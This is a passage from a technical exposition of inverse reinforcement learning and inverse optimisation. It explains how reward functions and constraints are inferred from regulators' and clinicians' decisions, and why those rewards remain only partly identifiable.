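An expert who never errs can't gain by departing from their policy $\pi$ for a single action, so $Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) \geq Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for every state and action. Checking single departures is enough, because if none of them helps, a longer series of departures doesn't help either. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, both sides of the inequality are linear in the unknown weights, and a computer can handle thousands of such inequalities. A record that covers 20 states with three actions each gives 40 inequalities, one for each action the expert didn't choose in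 each state.

Ng and Russell's version from 2000 assumed that the reward depends only on the state. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes it out for costs. For rewards, the signs turn round:

$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $P_{\pi}$ is the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, $P_a$ is the same table for someone who always takes action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}R$ lists the value of every state. This form suits a robot that only has to reach a certain place. A regulator's actions usually cost money in themselves, so regulatory records need the version with $R(s,a)$.

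Many reward functions satisfy the inequalities, so early researchers added a rule for choosing one. *Maximum-margin* methods choose the weights that make the expert's behaviour better than the alternatives by the largest margin. For example, the regulator's two solvent rulings put the value of preventing a cancer between $5 million and $8 million. If that value is $v$ million, banning one solvent was better than doing nothing by $10v - 50$ million dollars, and allowing the other was better than banning it by $80 - 10v$ million. The smaller of these two margins is largest at $v = 6.5$, where both are $15 million. But nothing in the rulings makes $6.5 million more likely than $5.5 million. If the regulator had made only the first ruling, the rule would give money no weight, because a ban looks best when its cost is ignored.

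In a long sequence there are far too many alternative policies to compare one by one. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship algorithm of 2004 therefore builds up a list of them. It first adds up each feature over the expert's record, with later years discounted, which gives the totals $\mu_E$. It then repeats two steps. The first finds the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of every policy on the list so far:

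$$\max_{t,\,w}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \mu_E \geq w \cdot \mu_i + t \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \lVert w \rVert \leq 1.$$

The method then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. When the margin $t$ is close to zero, some mixture of the listed policies has nearly the same feature totals as the expert, so it scores nearly as well as the expert under any weights. The final weights may not resemble the expert's, so the method is a poor choice for an audit.

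### Allowing for inconsistent experts

Real experts do different things in the same situation. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed *maximum-entropy IRL* in 2008 to deal with this. Their model gives every possible sequence $\xi$ a probability that rises with its total reward:

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi')}},$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ holds the sequence's feature totals. A sequence that scores one point less is about 2.7 times less likely, so small mistakes are common and expensive ones are rare. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and of all the models that reproduce the expert's average feature totals, this one is the most random. It therefore assumes as little as possible beyond those totals.

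To fit the weights, the analyst guesses their values, works out the behaviour they predict, and compares the predicted feature totals with those in the record. Suppose the lake was murky for three years in a typical decade under the agency that regulates the lakeside factory, but the current weights predict five. The analyst raises the penalty on murky water, recalculates, and keeps adjusting the weights until the totals match.

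The formula treats the expert as choosing a whole sequence at once, which is accurate only if actions have certain results. The regulator in the drug example couldn't choose what the study would find. When luck plays a part, the usual model applies the same idea to each action separately:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}\Big].$$

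The logarithm is the value of arriving in the next state and choosing inconsistently there too. Suppose that $b$ is one unit on this scale, that $h$ is 4.5 units, and that only the decision to wait is subject to error. Then $Q$ is 1 for waiting and 0 for withdrawing, so the regulator waits with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. Conversely, if agencies in this position waited 73% of the time, we can infer that waiting was better than withdrawing by $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about one unit.

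Economists had already built the same model, called *dynamic discrete choice*, which extends McFadden's logit to decisions with later consequences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two are equivalent. In the economists' version, the decision-maker always picks the best option, but the value of each option includes a private shock that the analyst can't see. The maximum-entropy version has no shocks and instead gives the decision-maker a bonus for acting randomly. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with the right mean and scale, both versions predict the same behaviour, and no amount of data can distinguish them. An auditor therefore can't tell from the decisions alone whether a doctor who departs from the usual treatment has noticed something about the patient or is merely inconsistent.

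The economists also developed two practical algorithms. John Rust developed the first in 1987 while studying when the head of maintenance at a Wisconsin bus company replaced engines. For each trial set of values, it applies the equation for $Q$ repeatedly until the results settle, then adjusts the values to make the recorded choices more probable. Kang shows that each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor, so reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes up to 44 passes at a discount factor of 0.9 and up to 459 at 0.99. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided most of this work by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the record and converting them into differences in value, as with the 73% above. Their method needs enough decisions in each kind of situation to estimate those probabilities well, which a regulator's archive may not have.

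Both algorithms return a single best estimate. *Bayesian IRL*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for every candidate function $R$ given the decisions $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\, P(R).$$

Suppose the analyst thinks, before seeing the drug decision, that the regulator is equally likely to put $h$ at $b$, $4b$ or $7b$. With errors on the same scale as before, the regulator would wait with probability 99%, 82% or 18%, respectively. After seeing it wait, the analyst should assign the three values probabilities of 50%, 41% and 9%. The decision makes $7b$ unlikely but barely separates $b$ from $4b$. Reading it as a one-off decision would have ruled out both $4b$ and $7b$.

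*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* describes how researchers apply the Bayesian method to hospital records to infer how much weight clinicians give to a patient's stability, oxygen levels and time on a ventilator. They then compute a treatment policy from those weights. The approach assumes that the clinicians had one coherent goal and that the records cover enough of the situations they faced. It is also slow, because the computer has to find the best policy again for each candidate set of weights.

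### Inverse optimisation for large plans

Some decisions are sequences in which the expert sets a few things many times. Others are single plans with thousands of settings, such as a course of radiotherapy or a budget. Inverse optimisation was developed largely for the second kind, which has too many alternatives to list.

For example, an oncologist might plan radiotherapy with two beams, one that reaches the tumour through the lung and one through the heart. Their doses $x_L$ and $x_H$ must add up to at least 60 units, and the lung beam can deliver at most 40. The oncologist wants to minimise $\theta_L x_L + \theta_H x_H$, where $\theta_L$ and $\theta_H$ measure how bad a unit of dose is for each organ. If the oncologist chose 40 units through the lung and 20 through the heart, the plan uses the lung beam at its limit, which minimises this sum only if $\theta_L \leq \theta_H$.

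For larger plans, Chan and colleagues describe a shortcut based on *shadow prices*. The shadow price $\lambda$ of a requirement is how much the best achievable score would improve if someone relaxed it by one unit. If the requirements have the form $Ax \geq b$ (where $b$ now lists the required amounts), a permitted plan $\hat{x}$ is optimal exactly when shadow prices exist with

$$\theta = A^{\mathsf{T}}\lambda, \qquad \lambda \geq 0, \qquad \lambda^{\mathsf{T}}(A\hat{x} - b) = 0.$$

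The last condition means that only requirements the plan meets exactly can have a positive multiplier. In the example, the tumour requirement has multiplier $\lambda_1$ and the limit on the lung beam has multiplier $\lambda_2$, so $\theta_H = \lambda_1$ and $\theta_L = \lambda_1 - \lambda_2$. This again gives $\theta_L \leq \theta_H$, without any comparison between plans.

The exact method is fragile. If the oncologist had chosen 30 and 30, perhaps because they are round numbers, the plan would be optimal only if $\theta_L$ and $\theta_H$ were equal. Data-driven methods, which tolerate an imperfect fit, can score each plan by how far it falls short of the best one. If dose to the heart were twice as bad as dose to the lung, the 30–30 plan would score 90, which is 12.5% worse than the best possible score of 80. *Gamma knife knowledge‐based planning with isocenter selection* uses this type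 of measure for a machine that treats brain lesions with narrow beams, because its planning problem was too large and its data too noisy for an exact fit. The data were predicted doses, so the weights describe the prediction rather than any oncologist's decision.

When an agency divides a budget among programmes whose prices change, the analyst can first test whether any goal at all fits the record. Suppose a health agency has $10 million a year for vaccination and screening. One year a unit of vaccination costs $1 million and a unit of screening $2 million, and it buys two of vaccination and four of screening. The next year the prices swap, and it buys four of vaccination and two of screening. Each year it could have bought the other year's combination for $8 million. No goal under which more of each programme is better can explain both choices. Krishnamurthy presents the general test, which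 Sydney Afriat published in 1967. If $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are the prices and purchases in year $k$, the record fits some such goal exactly when there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ with

$$\phi_s \leq \phi_k + \lambda_k\, \alpha_k \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_k) \quad \text{for all years } k \text{ and } s.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the value of what the agency bought in year $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the value of an extra dollar that year. If a goal fits, any increasing transformation of it also fits, so Krishnamurthy argues that a single estimate isn't useful and that analysts should report the whole set of goals that fit.

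A learner who only wants to give good advice may not need the set. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) uses the example of a medical resident who watches an attending physician choose treatments for a series of patients. The resident guesses the physician's weights, recommends the best treatment under those weights, and corrects the guess after seeing the physician's choice. The paper's method keeps the total loss from bad recommendations within a fixed multiple of $d$, the number of attributes that describe a treatment. As in apprenticeship learning, the weights behind good recommendations may still be wrong.

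The choice of method depends on the record and on what the analyst wants from it:

| Method | Treatment of mistakes | Result | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inequalities | None allowed | A set | Audits of short, consistent records |
| Maximum margin | None allowed, or a penalty for each | One function | Copying an expert's behaviour |
| Maximum entropy, dynamic discrete choice | Rarer the more they cost | One function, with a margin of error | Long, noisy records where the effects of actions are known |
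| Bayesian IRL | Any stated error model | A probability for each function | Short records, or uses that must allow for uncertainty |
| Inverse optimisation | None allowed, or a measured shortfall | A set or one function | Detailed plans with known requirements |

### Inferring limits as well as prices

Experts also work under limits that no benefit can override, unlike the harms considered so far, which a large enough benefit could justify. Since 1958, for example, US food law has barred any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however useful it is. An analyst who fitted a finite weight to rulings under that law would get an enormous value per cancer case, although the law did not let officials weigh that harm against benefits.

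An analyst cannot tell from a single case whether an agency is applying a fixed limit or putting a price on emissions. Suppose an agency limits every factory to 100 tonnes of emissions. If removing the last tonne costs one factory $1 million, the agency seems to value removing a tonne at $1 million or more. If it costs another factory $5 million, the value seems to be $5 million or more. An implied value that keeps rising with the cost of compliance suggests a limit, but the analyst can see this pattern only by comparing cases with very different costs.

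*Inverse constraint learning* infers such limits directly. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of several experts who want different things but obey the same rules, as reviewers at one agency might. Its algorithm groups the recorded sequences by similar preferences and fits maximum-entropy weights to each group. It then marks a state that no expert visited as forbidden if doing so makes the whole record sufficiently more probable, and repeats.

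Forbidding an unused option always makes the record more probable, because the model spreads its probability over fewer options. Suppose travellers have four equally good routes, and none of 20 recorded trips uses the fourth. Forbidding that route raises the probability of each trip from a quarter to a third and makes the whole record about 315 times as probable. If the fourth route was so poor that it would have attracted only 2% of trips, forbidding it makes the record only 1.5 times as probable. An option's absence from the record is good evidence of a limit only when the option was otherwise attractive. Likewise, an agency that has never approved a dangerous and useless drug may have no fixed limit on danger.

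Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm on a six-by-six grid with 20 simulated journeys, half by a traveller who preferred grass and half by one who preferred rocks. Neither could cross water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither traveller had visited. The researchers generated the journeys with the same maximum-entropy model that the algorithm assumes, so a real archive would probably be harder to learn from.

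Rejected options are much better evidence of a limit than unused ones, because someone considered and refused them. In *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022) wanted to recover the limits that oncologists really apply to radiotherapy plans for breast cancer, so they used both accepted and rejected plans. Planners work to written guidelines, such as a cap of 21.2 gray on the dose to the most heavily irradiated 25 cubic centimetres of the heart, but an oncologist can accept a plan that breaks the guidelines or reject one that meets them.

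They describe each plan by a list of measurements $x$ and look for limits of the form $a_\ell \cdot x \geq b_\ell$. Every accepted plan must satisfy all the limits, and every rejected plan must break at least one. Many sets of limits meet these conditions, so the method picks the one that lies as far as possible from the rejected plans. It also assumes the acceptable region is convex. If an oncologist accepted two plans and rejected one halfway between them, no set of limits would fit.

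The data covered 105 plans with 14 measurements each, and the model inferred ten limits. None of the accepted plans met all eight written guidelines. All of them met the two heart guidelines, but only 38% met one of the lung guidelines. In tests on plans not used to fit the model, oncologists had accepted 98.4% of the plans that satisfied the inferred limits, and 94.2% of the accepted plans satisfied those limits.

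These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Only five of the 105 plans were real, four accepted and one rejected. The researchers made the other 100 by randomly altering the doses in these five by up to 20%, and gave each copy its original's verdict without having an oncologist judge it. They then split the plans at random into training and test sets, so copies of the same patient's plan could appear in both. The test therefore shows that the model can recognise a modified version of a plan it has seen, and everything it learned about rejection came from a single patient.

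Limits in the form of ten equations over 14 measurements are also hard for an oncologist to check. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning limits that people can read. Their framework takes examples of good and bad behaviour, infers both a reward and a set of constraints, and links each constraint to a rule in ordinary English, such as one against revealing private data. A system then maximises the reward while keeping the expected total of each kind of violation below a threshold:

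$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_k(s_t,a_t)\Big] \leq H_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The method has so far been tested only in a text-based navigation task, where it reduced violations when the dangerous areas moved. Applied to an agency's archive, it could in principle turn a series of refusals into a draft rule for officials to correct. But the system would still be constrained by a function $C_k$, perhaps a neural network, and someone would have to check that this function matches the sentence describing it.

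### What clinical records have shown

Organ allocation is a real version of the drug example. A clinician may turn down a liver for a patient who needs one in order to wait for a better match. If the liver on offer would give six years of life, and the patient has an 80% chance of surviving until one that would give eight, waiting gives an expected 6.4 years. Treating the refusal as a one-off decision would wrongly imply that the patient was better off with no transplant than with that liver.

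*Inverse Online Learning* (2022) studied such decisions and allowed the clinicians' criteria to change over time. It estimated the weight they gave each fact about the patient and the organ in successive two-year periods. When the US allocation system introduced the MELD score, a measure of how ill a liver patient is, the score became the main consideration. Its weight then fell as clinicians grew reluctant to rely on one number. A single reward function for the whole period would average over this change and might not describe any year well. The paper also found that a bad outcome after a refusal made the next refusal less likely. Waiting was risky. A 2012 study cited in the paper found that 84% of patients who died on the waiting list had a MELD score of at least 15 and had previously declined an offer.

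Lung offers add another complication because one clinician's decision can influence the next. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (2024) used data from a US organisation that recovers organs for 215 hospitals and nine transplant centres. The organisation offers each lung to patients in ranked order. Those who provisionally accept can still refuse later, and a late refusal may suggest to patients further down the list that something is wrong with the organ. If ten centres refuse the same lung, nine of them might be relying on the first centre's judgement. An analyst who treated the refusals as independent would overestimate how demanding those nine centres are.

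Intensive care has been the most popular setting for IRL in medicine, with studies of sepsis, low blood pressure, and ventilation and sedation. The main difficulty is that hospital records mix good decisions with poor ones. *Smart Imitator* sorts clinicians' policies into optimal, suboptimal and non-optimal ones, then infers a reward function that reflects the differences between them. The inferred function can only be as good as the sorting. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that such comparisons yield no information from decisions that expert and non-expert clinicians make the same way, however much those decisions affect the patient. Much of intensive care is routine, so a large database may contain few useful comparisons.

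Other researchers have used IRL to flag a clinician's decision as poor when it departs from what most colleagues do. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) instead proposes treating a clinician's override of an AI system's recommendation as evidence that the recommendation was wrong. Overrides are also useful because the record shows the rejected option, which ordinary charts usually leave out.

Decisions may also seem to depart from the norm only because the record is incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives the example of doctors who always use treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, who are a quarter of the total, and treatment B for the rest. If the database omits blood pressure, standard IRL may lead to the conclusion that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time.

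Benac and colleagues' method measures how much missing information it would take to make the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal. It first fits one reward function to all patients using only the recorded facts. It then holds that function fixed and gives each patient the smallest correction that makes the recorded treatments look that way. The corrections don't identify the missing information, but if they are large, an analyst who trusts the doctors should look for better records before drawing conclusions about what the doctors value. Because the method assumes the doctors were close to optimal, it can't show whether a given departure came from an unrecorded fact or a mistake. Benac and colleagues tested it on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and real intensive-care data.

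## What the decisions leave undetermined

Better records would solve many of these problems, but not all of them. Even if an analyst had an unlimited record of an agency's decisions, full knowledge of what the agency knew at the time, and a correct model of its errors, many reward functions would still fit the record. Some of them would imply opposite actions if conditions changed.

### The feasible set

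The *feasible set* contains every reward function that fits the record under the stated choice model. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it out for several kinds of expert. Let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy, and let a subscript $R$ mark values calculated with the reward function $R$. If the expert never errs, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{exact}} = \Big\{R : V_R^{\pi_E}(s_0) = \max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(s_0)\Big\}.$$

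If the expert makes mistakes in the way the maximum-entropy model describes, it is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{noisy}} = \Big\{R : \pi_E(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_R(s,a')}} \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a\Big\}.$$

A second record has its own feasible set, and a function that explains both records must lie where the two sets overlap.

An expert's mistakes help the analyst, because the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option was than another. Choices by an expert who never errs show only which option was better. In a record of 20 states with three actions each, an inconsistent expert's choice frequencies give 40 equations, where errorless choices would give only 40 inequalities. But the reward function has 60 unknown numbers, one for each action in each state, so 20 of them stay undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen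 and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, in general, one number per state remains undetermined however long the record is.

### Functions that fit any record

A function that gives every outcome zero fits whatever an errorless expert does. Ruling it out doesn't help much because, as Cao and colleagues point out, an analyst could also give a positive reward to whatever the expert did and zero to everything else. Under such a function, the only explanation for an agency's bans would be that the agency likes to ban those products.

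An inconsistent expert with a zero reward would choose every option equally often, so any other pattern rules out a zero reward. The circular explanation is still possible, because the model reproduces the record perfectly if the analyst sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the expert takes it. This amounts to assuming that the expert never thinks ahead, and Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods make that assumption without stating it.

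The decisions also leave the scale of the function undetermined. An expert who makes no errors would make the same decisions if every reward were doubled. When the expert is inconsistent, as in the probit model of the asbestos rulings, the record determines the ratios between rewards but not their absolute size.

Decisions also don't reveal the zero point of the reward scale. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward in every year adds 10 to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An analyst therefore can't tell from an agency's decisions whether it regards the present state of the world as good or dreadful. The constant must apply to every state, however, because adding 1 only in years when a drug is on sale would make withdrawing it look worse.

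### Moving the harm from outcomes to actions

A more troublesome ambiguity is what the decision-maker dislikes. In the lakeside factory example, suppose that tightening the permit costs the regulator $2 million a year and that each murky year does $4 million of harm. As before, tightening lowers the chance that a clear lake turns murky from 30% to 5%, and a murky lake stays murky. At a discount factor of 0.9, murkiness that starts next year does $36 million of harm in present value. Leaving the permit alone for a year therefore leads to $10.8 million of expected harm, while tightening it reduces that to $1.8 million but costs $2 million.

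A different function, the "permit function", assigns no harm to murky water and attaches costs only to permit decisions. Beside a clear lake, leaving the permit alone costs the regulator $10.8 million and tightening it costs $3.8 million. Beside a murky lake, tightening still costs $2 million and leaving the permit alone costs nothing. The permit function ranks policies exactly as the original "water function" does, so an auditor could not determine from any record of this regulator's decisions, however long, whether the regulator cares about the lake or only about permits.

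The change from one function to the other is an example of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and two colleagues introduced in 1999 as a way to alter a reward function without altering the best policy. It takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and sets

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s').$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is $40 million for a murky lake and zero for a clear one. Over a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the additions sum to

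$$\Phi(s_0) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\Phi(s_1) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \dots = \Phi(s_0).$$

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the decision-maker can't change.

For an inconsistent expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left when the reward depends on the state and the action. Kang credits this theorem to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it for IRL. The argument is short. In the maximum-entropy model, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Writing out $Q$ and rearranging gives

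$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The record of decisions determines the policy $\pi$ but not the value function $V$, and Cao and colleagues show that every choice of $V$ yields a reward function that fits the record. Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour differ by a shaping term with potential $\Phi = V_1 - V_2$, so behaviour determines the reward only up to the choice of a function of the state.

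If the expert never errs, the feasible set of reward functions is larger still. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes this set exactly. The analyst can assign any value to each state, but must then give the chosen action the reward that makes those values consistent. Rejected actions can have any reward low enough to keep them worse than the chosen one. The analyst therefore can't tell from a record of perfect decisions whether a regulator thought a rejected option slightly worse or catastrophic.

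### What never varied in the record

As the fish in the earlier river example showed, a record puts no bound on the value of something that the options never affected differently. The general condition is easy to state for one-off decisions with a reward of the form $w \cdot \phi(x)$. Changing the weights from $w$ to $w + \delta$ makes no difference to the record if

$$\delta \cdot \big(\phi(x) - \phi(x')\big) = 0$$

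for every pair of options $x$ and $x'$ that the agency ever compared. This also covers features that vary but always move together. If every ban that prevented one cancer also prevented two cases of lung scarring, the record would fix only the value of the whole package, whether the agency cared about cancer, scarring or both.

In sequences of decisions, the same problem affects situations that the decision-maker never reached. Skalse and colleagues show that an expert's decisions don't constrain the rewards in states that no policy can reach. The rewards in states that the expert could have reached but avoided are almost as unconstrained. If a regulator withdraws every drug at the first confirmed death, we can infer that it thinks waiting isn't worth the risk, but not how it would compare a tenth death with a hundredth.

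### Approving for the outcome or for its own sake

Uncertain outcomes create a further ambiguity, which becomes dangerous when the odds change. Suppose an agency reviews applications to build a certain type of plant. An approval leads to a good result worth 2 with probability 0.9 and to an accident worth −10 with probability 0.1, while a refusal is worth 0. An approval is therefore worth

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 0.8.$$

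A reward function that ignores outcomes and assigns a reward of 0.8 to approval itself also fits the same approvals. If the agency errs as the maximum-entropy model assumes, both functions predict that it approves 69% of applications, so seeing its decisions on more applications of the same type would not distinguish them.

Then a new design raises the probability of an accident to 0.3. Under the function that assigns value to outcomes, an approval is now worth $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 10 = -1.6$, so the agency should refuse. Under the function that assigns value to approval itself, an approval is still worth 0.8. A system that learned this function would keep approving plants, with an expected loss of 1.6 per approval if the agency cares about outcomes.

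Many more functions fit the old approvals. If a good result is worth $g$ and an accident is worth $h$, the approval rate fixes only $0.9g + 0.1h = 0.8$, so each value of $h$ has a matching value of $g$. Approving the new design is then worth about $0.62 + 0.22h$. Refusal is right only if $h$ is below −2.8, and the old approvals contain no evidence about whether it is. If the agency never erred, we could infer even less from its approvals, only that $0.9g + 0.1h$ is at least zero.

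Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. They prove that it can make a learned function useless in new conditions. For any expected rewards we choose, some function fits the old record perfectly and gives the actions those rewards wherever the probabilities have changed. For instance, a function with $g = -1.3$ and $h = 19.7$ also makes an ordinary approval worth 0.8, but it makes approving the riskier design worth 5. Everyone would reject a function that rewards accidents, but only from common sense, since the approvals provide no evidence against it.

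The theorem applies only if rewards can depend on the result of an action. An analyst who lets them depend on the action alone gets a single reward for approval, 0.8, but only by assuming that the agency doesn't mind accidents. If the analyst instead treats "plant running safely" and "plant after an accident" as later states with their own rewards, potential shaping makes the rewards ambiguous again.

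### Watching decisions under other conditions

The most direct remedy is to see what the same agency does when the odds are different. Suppose it approves 17% of applications for the riskier design. Under the error model, this means that such an approval is worth about −1.6, which gives a second equation:

$$0.9g + 0.1h = 0.8, \qquad 0.7g + 0.3h = -1.6.$$

The only solution is $g = 2$ and $h = -10$.

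The conditions have to differ enough that small sampling errors don't greatly change the estimate. If sampling error raised the observed approval rate for the riskier design from 17% to 20%, the estimate of $h$ would move from −10 to about −9. But if that design had raised the accident probability only from 0.10 to 0.11, the agency would approve 66% of applications, and an observed rate of 71% would move the estimate of $h$ from −10 to about +9. Cao and colleagues give the same warning for sequential decisions: two environments may differ enough to determine the reward in theory, yet be so similar that small errors in the data cause large errors in the estimate.

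For sequences, the second set of conditions must rule out potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with the same reward function fix it up to a constant if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ in a suitable way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition in terms of potentials. The reward remains ambiguous if potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, neither of them constant, produce the same change in both environments:

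$$\Phi_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\Phi_1(s') = \Phi_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\Phi_2(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Observing a regulator with a different discount factor can help tell the two functions apart. Suppose a second regulator has a discount factor of 0.5 and faces the same kind of lake. Under the water function, murkiness starting next year does only $4 million of harm in present terms. Leaving the permit alone then does $1.2 million of expected harm, while tightening it costs a total of $2.2 million, so the regulator leaves it alone. Under the permit function, the regulator would still be charged $10.8 million for leaving the permit alone and $3.8 million for tightening it, so it would tighten. If the first regulator tightens and the second doesn't, the permit function can't explain both decisions.

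Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into one that a computer can check. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, two experts fix the reward up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1,$$

where $P^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. It can't reach the full $2n$ here because a constant always stays undetermined. The lake has two states, and the two regulators give a matrix of rank 3, which is enough. If the permit had no effect on the lake, the rank would be only 2, and a second discount factor would add too little.

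An analyst usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make a matrix appear to have a higher rank than it does. Rolland and colleagues therefore derive a safety margin that grows with the error in the estimates. In their simulations with exact probabilities, the method recovered the reward up to a constant on a grid of 100 squares, whether the two experts differed in how reliably their moves succeeded or in how heavily they discounted the future.

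But they also prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the whole reward function if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything the experts do. An agency may dislike droughts, but if it can't prevent them, its decisions will never show how much. This gap is harmless as long as nobody can influence the weather. If a system could, the record would give it no guidance on whether it should.

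A fixed end date can take the place of a second environment. In the last year of a programme, the future matters only through the state in which the programme ends. An analyst who knows how the agency values those final states can infer directly from the agency's choices that year how it compares the immediate rewards of different actions. The agency's choices in earlier years add information about how it compares the states. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices together determine the reward up to a constant if the reward function stays the same every year, every state can occur in the final year, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied mixes of states along the way.

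### Assuming shared values

The mathematics is the same whether the two records come from one agency at different times or from two agencies that share a reward function. In practice, shared values are a strong assumption. The impatient regulator would also have left the permit alone if it were as patient as the other regulator but thought a murky year did only $1 million of harm. Without independent evidence of the discount factors, an analyst cannot tell a difference in values from a difference in patience.

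The records can sometimes reveal that two agencies have different values, when no single function explains both agencies' decisions. But with only two options in each state, the data contain just one equation more than the rank condition uses, so most pairs of agencies will appear to have the same values. More options per decision make the test stricter. Even a single agency's values may change over time, as the changing criteria for liver transplants showed.

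### Restricting the form of the function

When only one record exists, the analyst can narrow the set of possible functions by making an assumption about the function. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, for example by setting the reward for refusal to zero. Magnac and Thesmar showed that fixing the reward of this *anchor action* determines all the other rewards, provided that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In Kang's version of the argument, the analyst first uses the choice frequencies to calculate the differences in value between the anchor and the other actions. Because the anchor's reward is known, one more equation gives the value of each state, and the analyst can then calculate the remaining rewards.

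Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit what behaviour the model can fit, but it can still badly distort the inferred values. Suppose the analyst of the patient lake regulator assumes that doing nothing costs nothing, and so gives "leave the permit alone" a reward of zero in both states. This is wrong beside a murky lake, where a year of doing nothing brings $4 million of harm. The inferred function would then assign no harm to murky water and about $430,000 of benefit to the act of tightening a permit beside a clear lake. That function fits the regulator's behaviour perfectly, but it would mislead an auditor, and a system using it would tighten permits that had no effect on the water.

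Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. Shaping the reward usually violates this assumption by making it depend on the action. According to Cao and colleagues, a single record determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials have the same expected value next year under every action. The lake example meets this condition because tightening the permit changes the chance of murkiness. But the regulator also cares about the $2 million cost of tightening, so the state-only assumption is false here.

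Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features is often easier to defend. Rolland and colleagues tested this restriction on a standard model of company investment, in which the firm can't influence shocks to its productivity. Data from two simulated firms gave a matrix of rank 552, but determining an unrestricted reward required a rank of 799. When the researchers assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two firms were enough to determine all three weights exactly. This works only if the list of features is complete, because an analyst who leaves out fish, for example, will still get a unique answer, but it will give fish no value.

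The analyst can also ask officials to compare short episodes, which Skalse and colleagues show can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping altogether. If officials compared a single clear year with a single murky one, ignoring what came before or after, their answers would directly show how harmful murkiness is. The result requires unlimited comparisons with the right pattern of random errors, and it assumes that officials can ignore the aftermath. The comparisons would also record officials' stated preferences rather than the choices they made when the consequences were real.

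### How much ambiguity a use can bear

An analyst doesn't always need to narrow the set. Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is a problem only if it changes the answer to the question at hand. Let $f(R)$ be the behaviour that a reward function $R$ would produce in the record, and let $g(R)$ be the answer the analyst needs. The record is sufficient if

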